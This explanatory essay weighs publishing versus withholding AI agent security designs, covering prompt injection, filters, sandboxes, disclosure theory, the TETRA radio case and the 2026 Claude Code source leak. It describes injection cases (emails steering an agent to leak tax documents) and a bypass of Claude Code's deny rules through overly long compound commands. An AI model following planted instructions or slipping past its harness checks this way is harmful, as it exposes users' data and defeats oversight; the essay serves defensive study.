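# Publishing security designs for AI agents: open release, dual use and security through obscurity

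## What a security design for AI agents contains, and the ways to release it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, send messages or change files as well as answer questions. A security design for an agent is the set of measures that limit what the agent can do, or how much harm follows, when someone misleads it. The people who build these measures have to decide whether to publish them. Publication lets other developers adopt a defence and researchers look for its faults. It also lets attackers study the defence and use it to protect any agents they run themselves. Such a defence is dual-use, meaning it can serve both protective and harmful purposes.

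Cryptographers were arguing about whether to keep designs secret in the 1880s, and computer security inherited the argument and much of their answer. Whether that answer fits AI agents depends on what a builder would publish. An agent's defences consist of ideas, code, trained models and settings, and an attacker gains something different from each.

### An agent that reads and sends email

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that call tools repeatedly in a loop on a person's behalf. For example, the owner of an email assistant might ask it to summarize unread mail. The ordinary software around the model, which developers call the harness, passes the request to the model, and the model produces a call to the mail-search tool. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the model's existing text.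 The model then produces either another call or the finished summary. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into those that retrieve information and those that change something outside the agent. The email assistant has both kinds, since it can read and send mail. Its environment is an inbox that any stranger can write to.

An agent that reads an inbox is exposed to prompt injection, which is text planted in material the agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its browser agent, describes a hypothetical email written to make an agent forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. The user asks only for a summary, but the agent opens the planted email along with the rest and, if the injection works, sends the documents.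 Kim and colleagues call this an indirect injection because the attacker has no access to the agent and only writes something it will later retrieve. A direct injection arrives in the user's own input. OpenAI also demonstrated an attack that its own automated attacker had found, in which the user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent sent the chief executive a letter of resignation.

It is less clear how often this happens outside the laboratory. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software risks, ranked prompt injection first in its August 2026 list for language-model applications, as it had in both earlier editions. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* noted that relatively few cases had been recorded.

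Developers have known about SQL injection, a similar-looking problem, for nearly thirty years. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and pass the visitor's text separately, so that the database can never interpret that text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no such fix is available for language models. A model receives one sequence of tokens (fragments of words) and predicts the next. The owner's request and the stranger's email sit in the same sequence, and the model has no built-in distinction between instruction and data. David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that a less privileged party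 can trick into using its privileges, and then working to make such attacks less likely and less damaging.

Vendors repair particular attacks. OpenAI retrains its agent against the prompt injections its automated attacker discovers, but thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Developers also cannot simply forbid the model to act on outside text. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that tool documentation is outside text too, and an agent has to follow it to use the tool.

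For ordinary flaws, researchers practise coordinated disclosure, which Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, describe as reporting a flaw privately first and publishing it after a delay that allows for a fix. This reason for temporary secrecy is weaker for prompt injection as a class, because there is no fix to wait for and everyone in the field already knows about it. The remaining question is whether to keep secret the defences that developers build around the model.

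### Four kinds of defence

A filter, or guardrail, is a classifier or second model that inspects an agent's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks what looks harmful. In the email assistant, it might screen each message before the main model receives it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that filters make attacks harder, since an attacker must now deceive two models, but classes them as heuristic because they cannot guarantee to stop every attack. A filter also needs a threshold, and a strict one will block harmless newsletters. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds that an agent can cause harm through a combination of steps that are each authorised. For example, the email assistant may normally open tax documents and send attachments, but it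 could leak a tax document by doing both.

Developers usually report a filter's performance as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal in a test. This rate depends heavily on who is attacking. A fixed test set contains attacks written earlier, often for other defences, whereas an adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence being tested. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites work in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences.

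The second kind of defence separates trusted from untrusted data. Its mildest version marks outside text so that the model can recognise it, but relies on the model to respect the marks. Stronger versions change the architecture. In the plan-then-execute design, the model fixes its list of actions before it sees any outside data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of the request "send today's schedule to my boss", for which the plan is to read the calendar and then write to the boss's address. An injection hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a step or a recipient, though it can still alter the body of the email. In their dual-model design, which they credit to the programmer Simon Willison, one model plans and holds the tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model processes that text and has no tools. The models exchange results as named variables, and ordinary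 software fills in the contents at the last moment. CaMeL, a later system, has the model write a whole program in advance. Reusable designs like these are called security patterns. They make an assistant less general, because it cannot do whatever an incoming email requires, and the quarantined model can still draft a reply that an attacker has shaped.

A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine restricts an agent's access to files, the network and processes. If the email assistant opens attachments inside one, code hidden in an attachment cannot search the rest of the disk or contact an unknown server. The sandbox does not protect tax documents already in the mailbox, because it has to let the assistant read and send mail. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues find the same limit in an agent that analyses databases, where information can still leak through the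 analysis itself even if the code is sandboxed.

Policy engines are software that allows or refuses each agent action according to written rules. One rule for the assistant might require the owner's approval for mail to addresses outside the company. Limited credentials also restrict what an agent can do. An access token that only permits reading cannot be used to send anything, whatever the model produces. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The assistant would then lose its sending tool while it handles strangers' mail. Good rules are hard to write because, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, the least privilege an agent needs depends on the task, which nobody knows until the user types it. Leaving the decision to the owner is also risky, since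 tired people approve things they should refuse.

Filters and the marking of untrusted text depend on a model's judgement. Sandboxes and policy engines apply fixed rules, unless a model writes them. Architectural separation combines the two by placing a fixed barrier between components that are themselves models. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that the difference matters because a monitor that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and attackers can search for those failures. An attacker who reads a sound fixed rule learns mostly which attacks won't work, but if the rule has a gap, reading it is the quickest way to find that gap.

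### The parts, and what an outsider can work out anyway

Builders can release six parts of a security design separately, so they rarely have to choose between publishing the whole design and hiding it. Someone who only uses the product can already infer some of these parts.

| Part | In the email assistant | What probing reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | The model that holds the sending tool never sees strangers' mail | Much of it, from what the assistant can and cannot do |
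| Specification | The exact rules for data flow and approval | The rules with visible effects |
| Code | The harness, policy engine and sandbox set-up | Behaviour, but not the source or its hidden bugs |
| Trained filter weights | The numbers inside the mail classifier | Verdicts on chosen messages, but not the numbers |
| Test suites | Sample attack emails with the expected results | Almost nothing |
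| Live configuration | Keys, blocking thresholds, detection rules | Thresholds roughly, some detection rules, and no keys if the model never receives them |

Suppose the outsider opens an account and writes to it from a second address. When they ask the assistant to email someone outside the company, an approval box appears, which reveals a policy rule. By making small changes to a test message, they can find roughly where the filter begins to block. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* states that attackers can almost certainly determine many of the guardrails by using the application and watching the results. The entry concerns the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer places before the conversation, and advises against treating it as a secret or a security control. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) supports that advice with the result in its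 title, from a study in which the attacker could only send chat messages. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, OWASP's 2026 list advises developers to assume that outsiders can also discover any tool descriptions and policy text the model receives.

A stranger who can only send mail to somebody else's assistant learns much less, perhaps only whether it replies. Builders can also withhold information from paying users. OpenAI hides its agent's reasoning traces from them but gives the traces to its own automated attacker, which the company considers an advantage over outside attackers. Withholding the traces supplements retraining and the other safeguards, which provide most of the protection.

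A test suite leaves no trace in the running product, so publication is practically the only way an outsider will see it. Readers can learn from it which attacks the builder had thought of, which makes it one of the more useful things for other builders to have.

### Forms of release

A research paper describes the idea, sometimes with a specification, and usually includes some test results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' paper presents six patterns and applies them to ten kinds of agent, but a developer who wants to use a pattern still has to build it. Open-source code removes that work because anyone may read, run and change it. Hall and colleagues repeat the security writer Bruce Schneier's caution that open code improves security only if people study it and the developers fix bugs promptly. Some releases fall between a paper and a full codebase. Chu supplemented a survey with a schema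 (a formal description of a data format), a validator that checks files against it and twelve unit tests, none of which exposes a working system.

An open standard is a specification published for anyone to implement, so that separately built products can work together. The Model Context Protocol does this for agents and tools. Keeping such a specification secret would defeat its purpose. A builder can also share material only with vetted parties, such as auditors, large customers or other developers, under terms that forbid passing it on. This suits detection rules, which are useful to other defenders but could also help attackers. The remaining option is to release nothing.

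One product can use several of these release methods at once, with the pattern in a paper, the policy engine on a public code site and the thresholds in a private file. The order of release matters more than the combination, because a builder can release more later but cannot recall what is already public.

### Relying on secrecy, and adding it

Security through obscurity means relying on the secrecy of a system's design as a main protection. The classic objection comes from the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, who set out six principles for military ciphers in *La Cryptographie militaire* (1883). One of them, as Hall and colleagues render it, is that a system should not depend on being secret, so that no harm follows if it falls into enemy hands. Claude Shannon, the mathematician who wrote *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), shortened this to the maxim that the enemy knows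 the system. In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas gives the modern version for cryptography, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and that designers should treat everything else as public.

For the email assistant, the access tokens and signing keys are keys in this sense. If one leaks, the operator issues another and the system is as secure as before. Many products also keep a filter's weights and thresholds secret, but these work poorly as keys because an operator cannot quickly change the filter's blind spots, and a new threshold leaves most of them in place. A defence that works only while outsiders don't know its blind spots fails Kerckhoffs's test.

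The principle requires designers to assume that attackers know the design, but it does not require them to publish it. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system may make it harder to attack, since attackers first have to find out how it works. They object that relying on secrecy creates false confidence, and that closed systems tend to become less robust over time because fewer people examine them.

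As one layer of defence among several, secrecy mainly adds delay. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) gives a stylised model of this. The attacker starts with a probability distribution over the unknown features of a system, sends an input, observes the response and updates the distribution by Bayes' rule. The defender chooses a design once, and wants it to limit both the chance of a harmful outcome and how much the responses reveal about the unknown features (measured as mutual information), against any attacker with a limited number of attempts. The model frames the problem but does not measure how much delay a real product gains.

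Hiding a filter's thresholds delays attackers, and the delay is more useful if the operator is monitoring the system. David C expects attackers to need several tries to hone an injection, and recommends logging failed tool calls because they may expose an attack early. If the thresholds are hidden, attackers have to make those tries on the live system, where the operator can see them. Once the filter's weights are public, an attacker can practice on a private machine, and the operator sees nothing until the attacker uses a version that works.

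## When publishing a defence helps defenders more than attackers

Hiding a design can delay attackers, but it also keeps the defence from other developers. Peter Swire, a law professor and former privacy official in the Clinton administration, tried to work out when the harm to defenders outweighs the delay to attackers. His 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, starts from two slogans that cannot both be right in every situation. Most computer security experts know the rule "there is no security through obscurity", while military and intelligence experts grew up with the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships".

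### Swire's four cases

Swire asks how much a disclosure helps attackers by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much it helps defenders by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them to the problem. He rates each effect as high or low and names the four combinations. The table pairs his names with examples from the email assistant.

| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
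|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public Domain: the fact that agents are open to prompt injection | Open Source: a design that keeps strangers' mail away from the model with the sending tool |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military: one company's blocking threshold | Information Sharing: detection rules for an attack now under way |

Parts of a single product can fall in every cell of the model, so the model works best when applied to each disclosure separately. An attacker who knows a filter's blocking threshold knows how far they can go without being blocked, but another company can't use the number because its filter and mail are different. Detection rules for a current attack help both attackers and defenders, so it makes sense to share them privately.

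Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most where a system has many third-party users, nobody can reach only the friendly ones, and nobody has the authority to order them to install a defence. By contrast, an army can identify its own soldiers and give them orders. Most agent developers are like those third-party users, because there are a great many of them and nobody has a list. A vendor that hosts an agent for its customers is closer to the army, because it can change the defence for all of them with one update.

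Swire only partly agrees with open-source advocates. According to Cybersecurity Wiki, they assume that disclosure gives attackers little help, improves the design of defences and spreads good defences to other people. Swire thinks secrecy helps more often than they admit, because one or more of these assumptions often fails. For agent defences, the third assumption is the easiest to overlook, and it fails when nobody implements the published defence.

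### Cheap, repeated attacks

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft of the model, Swire (2001) compares a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser who doesn't know about the pit may fall in. One who jumps clear will walk round it next time and can tell others where it is. So the value of hiding a defence depends on whether attackers come once or repeatedly, how much they learn from each attack, and how easily they can share what they learn.

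Computer defences usually do badly on all of these. Swire reports that the US military counted more than 10,000 attacks a month on its systems. Packaged software is even harder to protect with traps, because an attacker can get many copies. He imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which freeze it permanently. An attacker who needed their only copy would hesitate to risk it, but with many copies they can try each way in turn and post the answer online.

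The draft also has a dynamic half, in which attacks and outside testing prompt repairs, so an open system may become more secure over time even if openness hurts it at first. Aitel (2004), replying to Swire on the Full Disclosure mailing list, rejected arguing from physical analogies. He asked whether Swire would know if someone had hacked him that day, as he would surely know if someone had stolen his chair. The objection matters most for the dynamic half, because defenders cannot learn from attacks they never notice.

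Swire makes an exception for surveillance, because attackers discover a hidden pit when someone falls in, but a burglar can pass a hidden camera many times without learning that it exists. He therefore thinks openness suits firewalls and packaged software, but that the case for keeping surveillance confidential in physical security also applies to intrusion detection in computer security. Defenders can also change a password or key, which makes the next attack a first attack again. Swire suggests shipping software in many slightly different versions for the same reason, though he concedes that the variations could introduce bugs.

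This reasoning applies to some attacks on agents better than others. An attacker with an account on the email assistant can probe it repeatedly at almost no cost, and if many companies run the same model in the same harness, an injection that works on one may well work on the rest. Secrecy should last longer against a stranger who can only send mail to somebody else's assistant, at least until they open an account.

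The distinction between pits and cameras is also useful for filters. An attacker learns something each time a filter visibly blocks a message, but learns nothing from a monitor that only alerts the operator until the operator acts on the alert. On Swire's reasoning, a builder should keep the alert rules private but publish the architecture, since persistent attackers can largely work it out anyway and other developers can copy it.

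This depends on how much attackers learn from each attempt, which Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, thought was harder to estimate than Swire had allowed. Swire agreed in a comment under the post. A defender who underestimates how much attackers learn will expect a secret to last for weeks when it won't. Shostack added that nobody really knows how efficiently attackers trade information with each other. Swire's interviews with network security experts for the 2001 draft had suggested that knowledge of attacks often spread surprisingly slowly, because many attackers followed scripts they did not understand and were stuck if a step failed. Those interviews took place long before attackers could ask a language model why a step had failed.

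### GPT-2 and the borrowed argument

AI researchers took up the question when deciding how to release a new capability rather than a defence. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, and held back the trained weights of its larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released the model in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from software security.

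*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how OpenAI's critics also borrowed arguments from computer security. A University of Washington team published the code for Grover, its fake news generator, arguing that malicious actors could easily build their own and that defenders needed to understand the threat. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them pointed out that researchers who find a software flaw often wait only about a month to publish it, while OpenAI had waited several. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay by arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When he later released his own team's model in full, he argued that they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness.

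Shevlane and Dafoe reply that the argument for disclosure in software depends on features particular to software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Other fields lack some or all of these advantages. In 2003 a researcher with a computer security background published a weakness in the master-key systems of offices and apartment buildings. The only complete remedy was to replace the systems, building by building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge is worse, since it helps someone build a bomb but doesn't help anyone defend against one.

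### What decides the balance

Shevlane and Dafoe list factors to weigh before publishing research that people could misuse. An agent defence is a slightly unusual case because publishing it is itself a partial fix.

Shevlane and Dafoe begin with counterfactual possession, meaning what each side would know without the publication. Attackers may discover the knowledge themselves or get it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude the possibility that another researcher will soon publish the same thing, and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Outsiders can already infer the email assistant's approval rule, so publishing it would tell attackers little. A large AI company might well invent a good architecture unaided, but a firm with two developers probably wouldn't, so it has more to gain from publication.

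Knowledge is also useless to people who can't apply it. Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. The zone differs between the parts of a release. An original insight matters most to capable people who had nearly found it themselves, code to less capable people, and trained weights to those who could not afford the training. The form of release therefore matters for agents. A paper on an architecture mainly helps people who can build one, while a working sandbox also protects companies that can't.

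Transferability is the ease with which someone can turn defensive knowledge into a better attack. Grover provides an example. When its team used a detector to discard the articles it recognised as machine-written, the ones left over were harder to detect, unless the team retrained the detector on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe take this as a reason against making a detector freely available. A prompt-injection filter has the same problem, since attackers can discard every message it catches and keep the rest. An approval rule for outside mail transfers much less, because knowing the rule doesn't produce the approval. (Attackers can also use a published defence to protect their own agents, which is a separate cost.)

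The next factor is whether an effective fix exists or the weakness is part of the system's foundations. Prompt injection is a foundational weakness, so publishing another attack doesn't lead to a complete fix. Publishing an architecture that limits the damage does help, even though the weakness remains.

The last factor is how hard the fix is to spread. A website's owner can change its code once for everybody, but people rarely replace their locks or change their habits. Architectural defences for agents are relatively hard to spread because each developer has to rebuild their assistant and give up some of its capabilities, and may decide not to bother. Sandboxes and policy engines are easier to spread, especially if a popular harness switches them on by default.

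Based on these factors, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively argue that publication will reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI misuse exploits social habits. For example, criminals in one case imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no software patch can remove the habit of trusting a familiar voice. Detecting artificial voices on calls is only a partial solution, because it could require surveillance and heavy computation, and could raise false alarms about ordinary conversations.

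That warning applies to only part of an agent's defences. A sandbox is ordinary software, and maintainers can usually patch the holes researchers find in it, so past experience with software disclosure is a fair guide to the effects of publishing its design. That experience applies poorly to filters and other defences that rely on a model's judgement, because attackers can train against a published detector and no patch permanently removes its blind spots.

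### The case for transparency, and an exception

Hall and colleagues draw a more favourable lesson from computer security, citing the competitions that the US standards agency NIST uses to choose cryptographic algorithms. Entrants must publish full descriptions of their algorithms, and outsiders try to break them. Companies then use the algorithms that withstand these attempts, even in products whose wider design they keep secret. This is a form of partial publication, in which the part that most needs scrutiny is public.

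Their longest example is anonymised data. Organisations once posted supposedly anonymous census records, film-viewing histories and student data online. Experts had voiced doubts, but practice changed only after researchers showed that they could identify people in the data. Researchers also developed differential privacy, a mathematical framework for reasoning about some of the risks of identification. Open criticism produced better methods and more caution. But nobody could withdraw the data already online, so the case is also a warning about what to release in the first place.

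Hall and colleagues also want builders to publish threat models that state what a system does not protect against. This would be valuable for agents, because a company that installs a sandbox needs to know that an assistant with access to the mailbox can still leak emails. Attackers would read this too, but most of them could find the gap by using the product, while the company might not find it until something went wrong.

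Hall and colleagues make one large concession, which is that disclosing a metric makes it easier to game. Developers train AI systems, and the guardrails they add afterwards, to do well on some metric, and Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Full disclosure could therefore by itself make a system less useful for its purpose, and Hall and colleagues know of no good analogue for this in security research. They still favour openness about metrics, because an analyst who cannot see them will misunderstand the system, and because some complaints, such as those about bias, are about the metrics themselves.

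This concession affects an agent's filter more than any other part of its defences, because the filter's score is a metric, and an attacker with the weights can revise a message until the score falls below the threshold. Hall and colleagues do not demand full disclosure, so a builder could follow most of their advice by publishing the filter's purpose, error rates and threat model, and giving the weights to testers under agreed terms. On this point, Hall and colleagues are closer to Shevlane and Dafoe than their conclusions suggest. Both papers rely on history and analogy, and neither measures how often publication has prevented or caused attacks.

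### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how these factors combine. Suppose 1,000 companies have deployed email assistants and 10% of them suffer a successful attack each year, causing 100 incidents. Another company has developed a new security pattern and used it to cut its own risk by 60%, from 10% to 4%. If it publishes the pattern, attackers will study it and succeed against it 25% more often. Anyone using the pattern will then face a risk of 5%, half the original.

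If 20% of the companies adopt the pattern, 200 of them face a 5% risk and suffer 10 incidents. The other 800 still face 10% and suffer 80, so the total falls from 100 to 90. If only 2% adopt it, the 20 adopters suffer one incident and the remaining 980 suffer 98, for a total of 99. If a share *a* of the companies adopts it, the expected number of incidents is 100 × (1 − 0.5*a*).

Publication might also increase successful attacks on everyone, for instance if the paper taught attackers something about agents in general. Call that increase *g*. Publication then does net harm if

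(1 + *g*) × (1 − 0.5*a*) > 1.

At 20% adoption, publishing helps attackers more than defenders if *g* exceeds about 11%. At 2% adoption, the threshold is only about 1%, so even small side effects can outweigh the benefit when few people adopt a pattern.

Adoption matters more in this example than the help attackers get from studying the pattern. Publication would have to raise attackers' success rate against the pattern from 4% to 10% to cancel an adopter's benefit. Releasing a paper without code could plausibly cut adoption from 20% to 2%, which would remove nine-tenths of the total benefit. The author could do more good by making the pattern easy to install than by hiding its details.

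Sharing the pattern privately might be better still. Suppose the author gives it to 100 trusted companies and nobody leaks it. Those companies face a 4% risk and suffer four incidents, while the other 900 suffer 90, for a total of 94. Publication results in fewer incidents only if more than 12% of the companies adopt the published version, so it is the better choice at 20% adoption but not at 2%.

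The calculation assumes that attackers give up when a defence stops them. The management scientist Kyle Hunt uses airport screening to explain why that may be wrong, in a University at Buffalo news release (2025) about an experiment on disclosing defences. When an agency announces new technology at certain airports, attackers may give up, but they may also change their method or choose an airport without it. If half of the 10 incidents that adopters avoid at 20% adoption happen to other companies instead, the total is 95 rather than 90. Non-adopters then have more incidents than before, even though the total is still lower.

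Publishing the pattern raises the author's own risk from 4% to 5%, an increase of a quarter. Other companies could avoid 10 incidents a year, but the calculation includes no benefit to the author that offsets the added risk. An author who considers only their own security will therefore withhold a pattern that would make the whole group safer.

Swire's 2006 article on such conflicts, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, distinguishes security motives from competitive ones. A company may keep a trade secret to stay ahead of its rivals, or publish an open standard because wide use will bring it business. Either motive can lead a company to disclose more or less than would be best for everyone. A vendor that publishes an agent defence may therefore want customers or reputation, and one that cites security when it withholds a defence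 may be protecting a product.

### TETRA

The radio standard TETRA (Terrestrial Trunked Radio) provides a test of these arguments, because its owners kept part of the design secret for more than 25 years and then changed their minds. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) standardised TETRA in 1995. Police forces, armies, railways and power companies in more than 100 countries use it, and some use it to send commands to equipment. According to Midnight Blue's *TETRA:BURST*, ETSI showed the encryption algorithms, TEA1 to TEA4, only to a limited number of parties who signed non-disclosure agreements. All four nominally have 80-bit keys. TEA2 was for European emergency services and TEA3 for emergency services elsewhere, while TEA1 and TEA4 were for commercial use and restricted exports.

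Midnight Blue, a Dutch security consultancy, began studying the TETRA radio standard in January 2021. Its researchers extracted algorithms from a Motorola radio bought online, reverse-engineered them, and found five vulnerabilities, two of them critical. One critical flaw was in the standard itself and could expose traffic whichever algorithm a network used, unless users had added end-to-end encryption. The other was in TEA1, one of the algorithms. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-24402* (2023), an entry in a public vulnerability database, confirms that a step in TEA1 compresses the 80-bit key to 32 bits.

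An 80-bit key has about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible values, while a 32-bit key has about 4.3 billion, so an attacker has roughly 280 trillion times fewer to try. Zetter, in *Standards Body Considers Uncloaking Secret Encryption Algorithms*, reports that the researchers cracked a key in less than a minute on a standard laptop. ETSI responded that 32 bits had been appropriate in the late 1990s, according to Crypto Museum, and the researchers answered by running the attack on a laptop from 1998.

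Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, told Zetter that export rules had made the short key necessary and that the British government had strongly recommended keeping the algorithms secret. Midnight Blue calls the weakening a backdoor, but *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, a later analysis, calls that label debatable. Either way, customers thought they had bought 80-bit encryption. Zetter found at least two dozen critical infrastructure operators in the United States using TEA1, including electric utilities, chemical plants, an oil refinery and three international airports. Some police and military users in other countries also relied on it.

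Secrecy had delayed the discovery of the flaws, and therefore their repair. Midnight Blue notes that nobody had done in-depth public research on TETRA's security in more than 20 years. ETSI was already three years into designing replacement algorithms when the flaws were found, but Murgatroyd acknowledged that the researchers had shown his committee three vulnerabilities it wasn't really aware of. The delay also left customers without a warning that would have let them add their own protection.

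It is unknown whether attackers had used the flaws in the meantime. ETSI (2023) said in July 2023 that it knew of no exploitation on working networks. Midnight Blue had no hard evidence of any either, but pointed out that operators could not have detected an attack on TEA1, since the attacker only has to listen. This raises Aitel's question about the chair, and it means a long period without known attacks is poor evidence that the secret held. The case also fits Swire's account of repeated attacks, because anyone could buy a radio, study it for as long as they liked and record traffic without the operator noticing. Governments that had insisted on weak exports presumably knew of the weakness without having to study a radio.

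Repairing these flaws was closer in difficulty to repairing master-key locks than to fixing a website. Some flaws needed new firmware in radios around the world, and TEA1 had no patch, so its users had to add end-to-end encryption. The researchers allowed time for this. They contacted the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre on 14 December 2021, a detailed advisory went to affected organisations on 2 February 2022, and the researchers went public on 24 July 2023, with technical details following on 9 August. The centre's guidelines suggest six months for hardware flaws, but the researchers waited more than 19. They went public in part to reach owners they could not find privately, which is Swire's problem of reaching only the friendly users. They published the algorithms and a research paper but withheld their attack code.

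ETSI finished three replacement algorithms in October 2022 and expected them to secure TETRA networks for at least 20 years (ETSI, 2022). In July 2023, Murgatroyd said that these would stay secret too. He accepted that ETSI was free to publish them, but told Zetter he did not know why it didn't. After heavy criticism, including from some of ETSI's own members, his committee reached full consensus in October 2023 to publish all of TETRA's air-interface encryption algorithms, old and new. ETSI (2023) announced the decision on 14 November. It explained that secrecy had been common practice in the early 1990s, that governments now rely on public algorithms such as AES, the American encryption standard, and that outside scrutiny lets people find and fix flaws before an algorithm is widely used. ETSI's *TETRA Air Interface Security, Algorithms specification* (2024), which covers the original authentication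 algorithms, is dated July 2024.

TETRA is strong evidence against keeping a design secret from the people who depend on it, but more limited evidence about secrecy in general. Midnight Blue lists several other telecommunications standards whose secret encryption turned out to be weak, but such lists leave out secret designs that nobody has broken. TETRA's worst flaw was also deliberate, so secrecy hid a known weakness from customers, which is different from hiding a design from attackers when it was meant to be secure. The lesson also doesn't carry over directly to prompt-injection filters, which have no replaceable keys.

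ETSI had advised TEA1 users to use end-to-end encryption, but the same researchers later found a weakness there too. According to Schneier's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios*, at least one implementation of the encryption ETSI endorsed starts with a 128-bit key and compresses it to 56 bits.

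## The Claude Code source leak of March 2026

Unlike TETRA's owners, who chose when to publish their algorithms, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published the source of its coding agent by mistake. The agent, Claude Code, runs in a developer's terminal, where it edits files and executes commands. Its source was closed until 31 March 2026, when thousands of outsiders could read the whole harness, including its defences. Their findings give some idea of how useful the secrecy had been.

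### What got out

Developers can install Claude Code from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The shipped program was minified, which means a tool had stripped the comments and shortened the names. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File*, version 2.1.88 also contained a source map, a debugging file that links minified code to the original. The map pointed to the complete source in Anthropic's cloud storage, where anyone could download it. The security researcher Chaofan Shou posted the discovery on X. VentureBeat reported that the source had 512,000 lines in 1,906 files and included the full permission model and every check on shell commands.

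Anthropic withdrew the package, but *Inside Claude Code* reports that people had already forked the code (made their own linked copies on GitHub) more than 40,000 times. Zscaler, a security company, later reported over 82,000 forks for some repositories. GitHub briefly took down more than 8,000 copies and adaptations after Anthropic sent it a copyright notice. Anthropic told VentureBeat that it had meant to target only one repository and its forks, but that this repository belonged to a network connected to Anthropic's own public one. It retracted the notice for everything except the repository it had named. By then, programmers had used AI tools to rewrite the program in other languages, which made the copies even harder to recall.

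The leak did not include the model's weights. Anthropic told Fortune that it involved no sensitive customer data or credentials, and called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). In Kerckhoffs's terms, the leak exposed the system but none of the keys, so a well-designed harness should have been about as secure after it as before.

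### How the deny rules failed

Claude Code's users can write three kinds of permission rule. An allow rule approves certain commands automatically, an ask rule makes the program request approval every time, and a deny rule blocks a command. A developer might allow the usual build tools and deny programs that send data over the network. The rules work as a small policy engine, and a deny rule should still block the command even after a prompt injection has misled the model.

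*Critical Claude Code vulnerability*, published by the security firm Adversa AI on 2 April 2026, describes a way past Claude Code's deny rules. Bash, a common command shell, lets a user join several commands into one, and Claude Code checked each part against the rules. Very long commands made the interface freeze, so Anthropic's engineers capped the number of parts the program would check. Above the cap, it skipped the deny rules altogether and asked the user whether to proceed. A comment in the source code described this as a safe default, on the grounds that legitimate users do not write commands that long. But in an agent the model writes the commands, and instructions planted in a project's files could lead it to write a very long one.

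Adversa's claim that the rules failed silently is only partly right. In its demonstration, Claude Code displayed a warning that the command had too many parts to check individually, but not that one part was on the user's own forbidden list. A careful developer could still have refused the command. In an automated run, nobody is there to refuse, and Adversa warns that the program may approve the command by itself. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026) quotes Adversa as saying that the model itself also refused some obviously malicious commands during testing, though the firm expected a better disguised injection to get through.

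Adversa argues that the flaw exists because security checks use up tokens that a vendor would rather use for the user's work. Its own findings don't support this very well, because it says that matching a command against the deny rules takes little computation, and it recommends doing that first and capping only the slower analysis. The engineers seem to have dropped the check to keep the interface responsive, but they could have kept the check without making the interface less responsive.

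### Whether the leak led to the finding

Adversa credits the leak for its discovery of the flaw, which it says it made with the help of an AI agent within hours of the source becoming public. It cites the file, the line numbers and an internal ticket about the freezing interface. But Claude Code also displayed a notice that it had not checked the parts of a long command, so a patient tester could have found the flaw without the source. Reading the code made the discovery much quicker and showed Adversa where to look.

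The source also showed that Anthropic had already written a newer command parser, the component that splits a command into its parts, which checked the deny rules before falling back to asking the user. Testing would not have revealed this. According to Adversa, the company had tested the stricter version but not enabled it in public builds. Anthropic therefore didn't need outsiders to work out the right design, but outsiders who read the source could ask why customers weren't getting it. Discussions of open source tend to focus on finding bugs and leave out this use.

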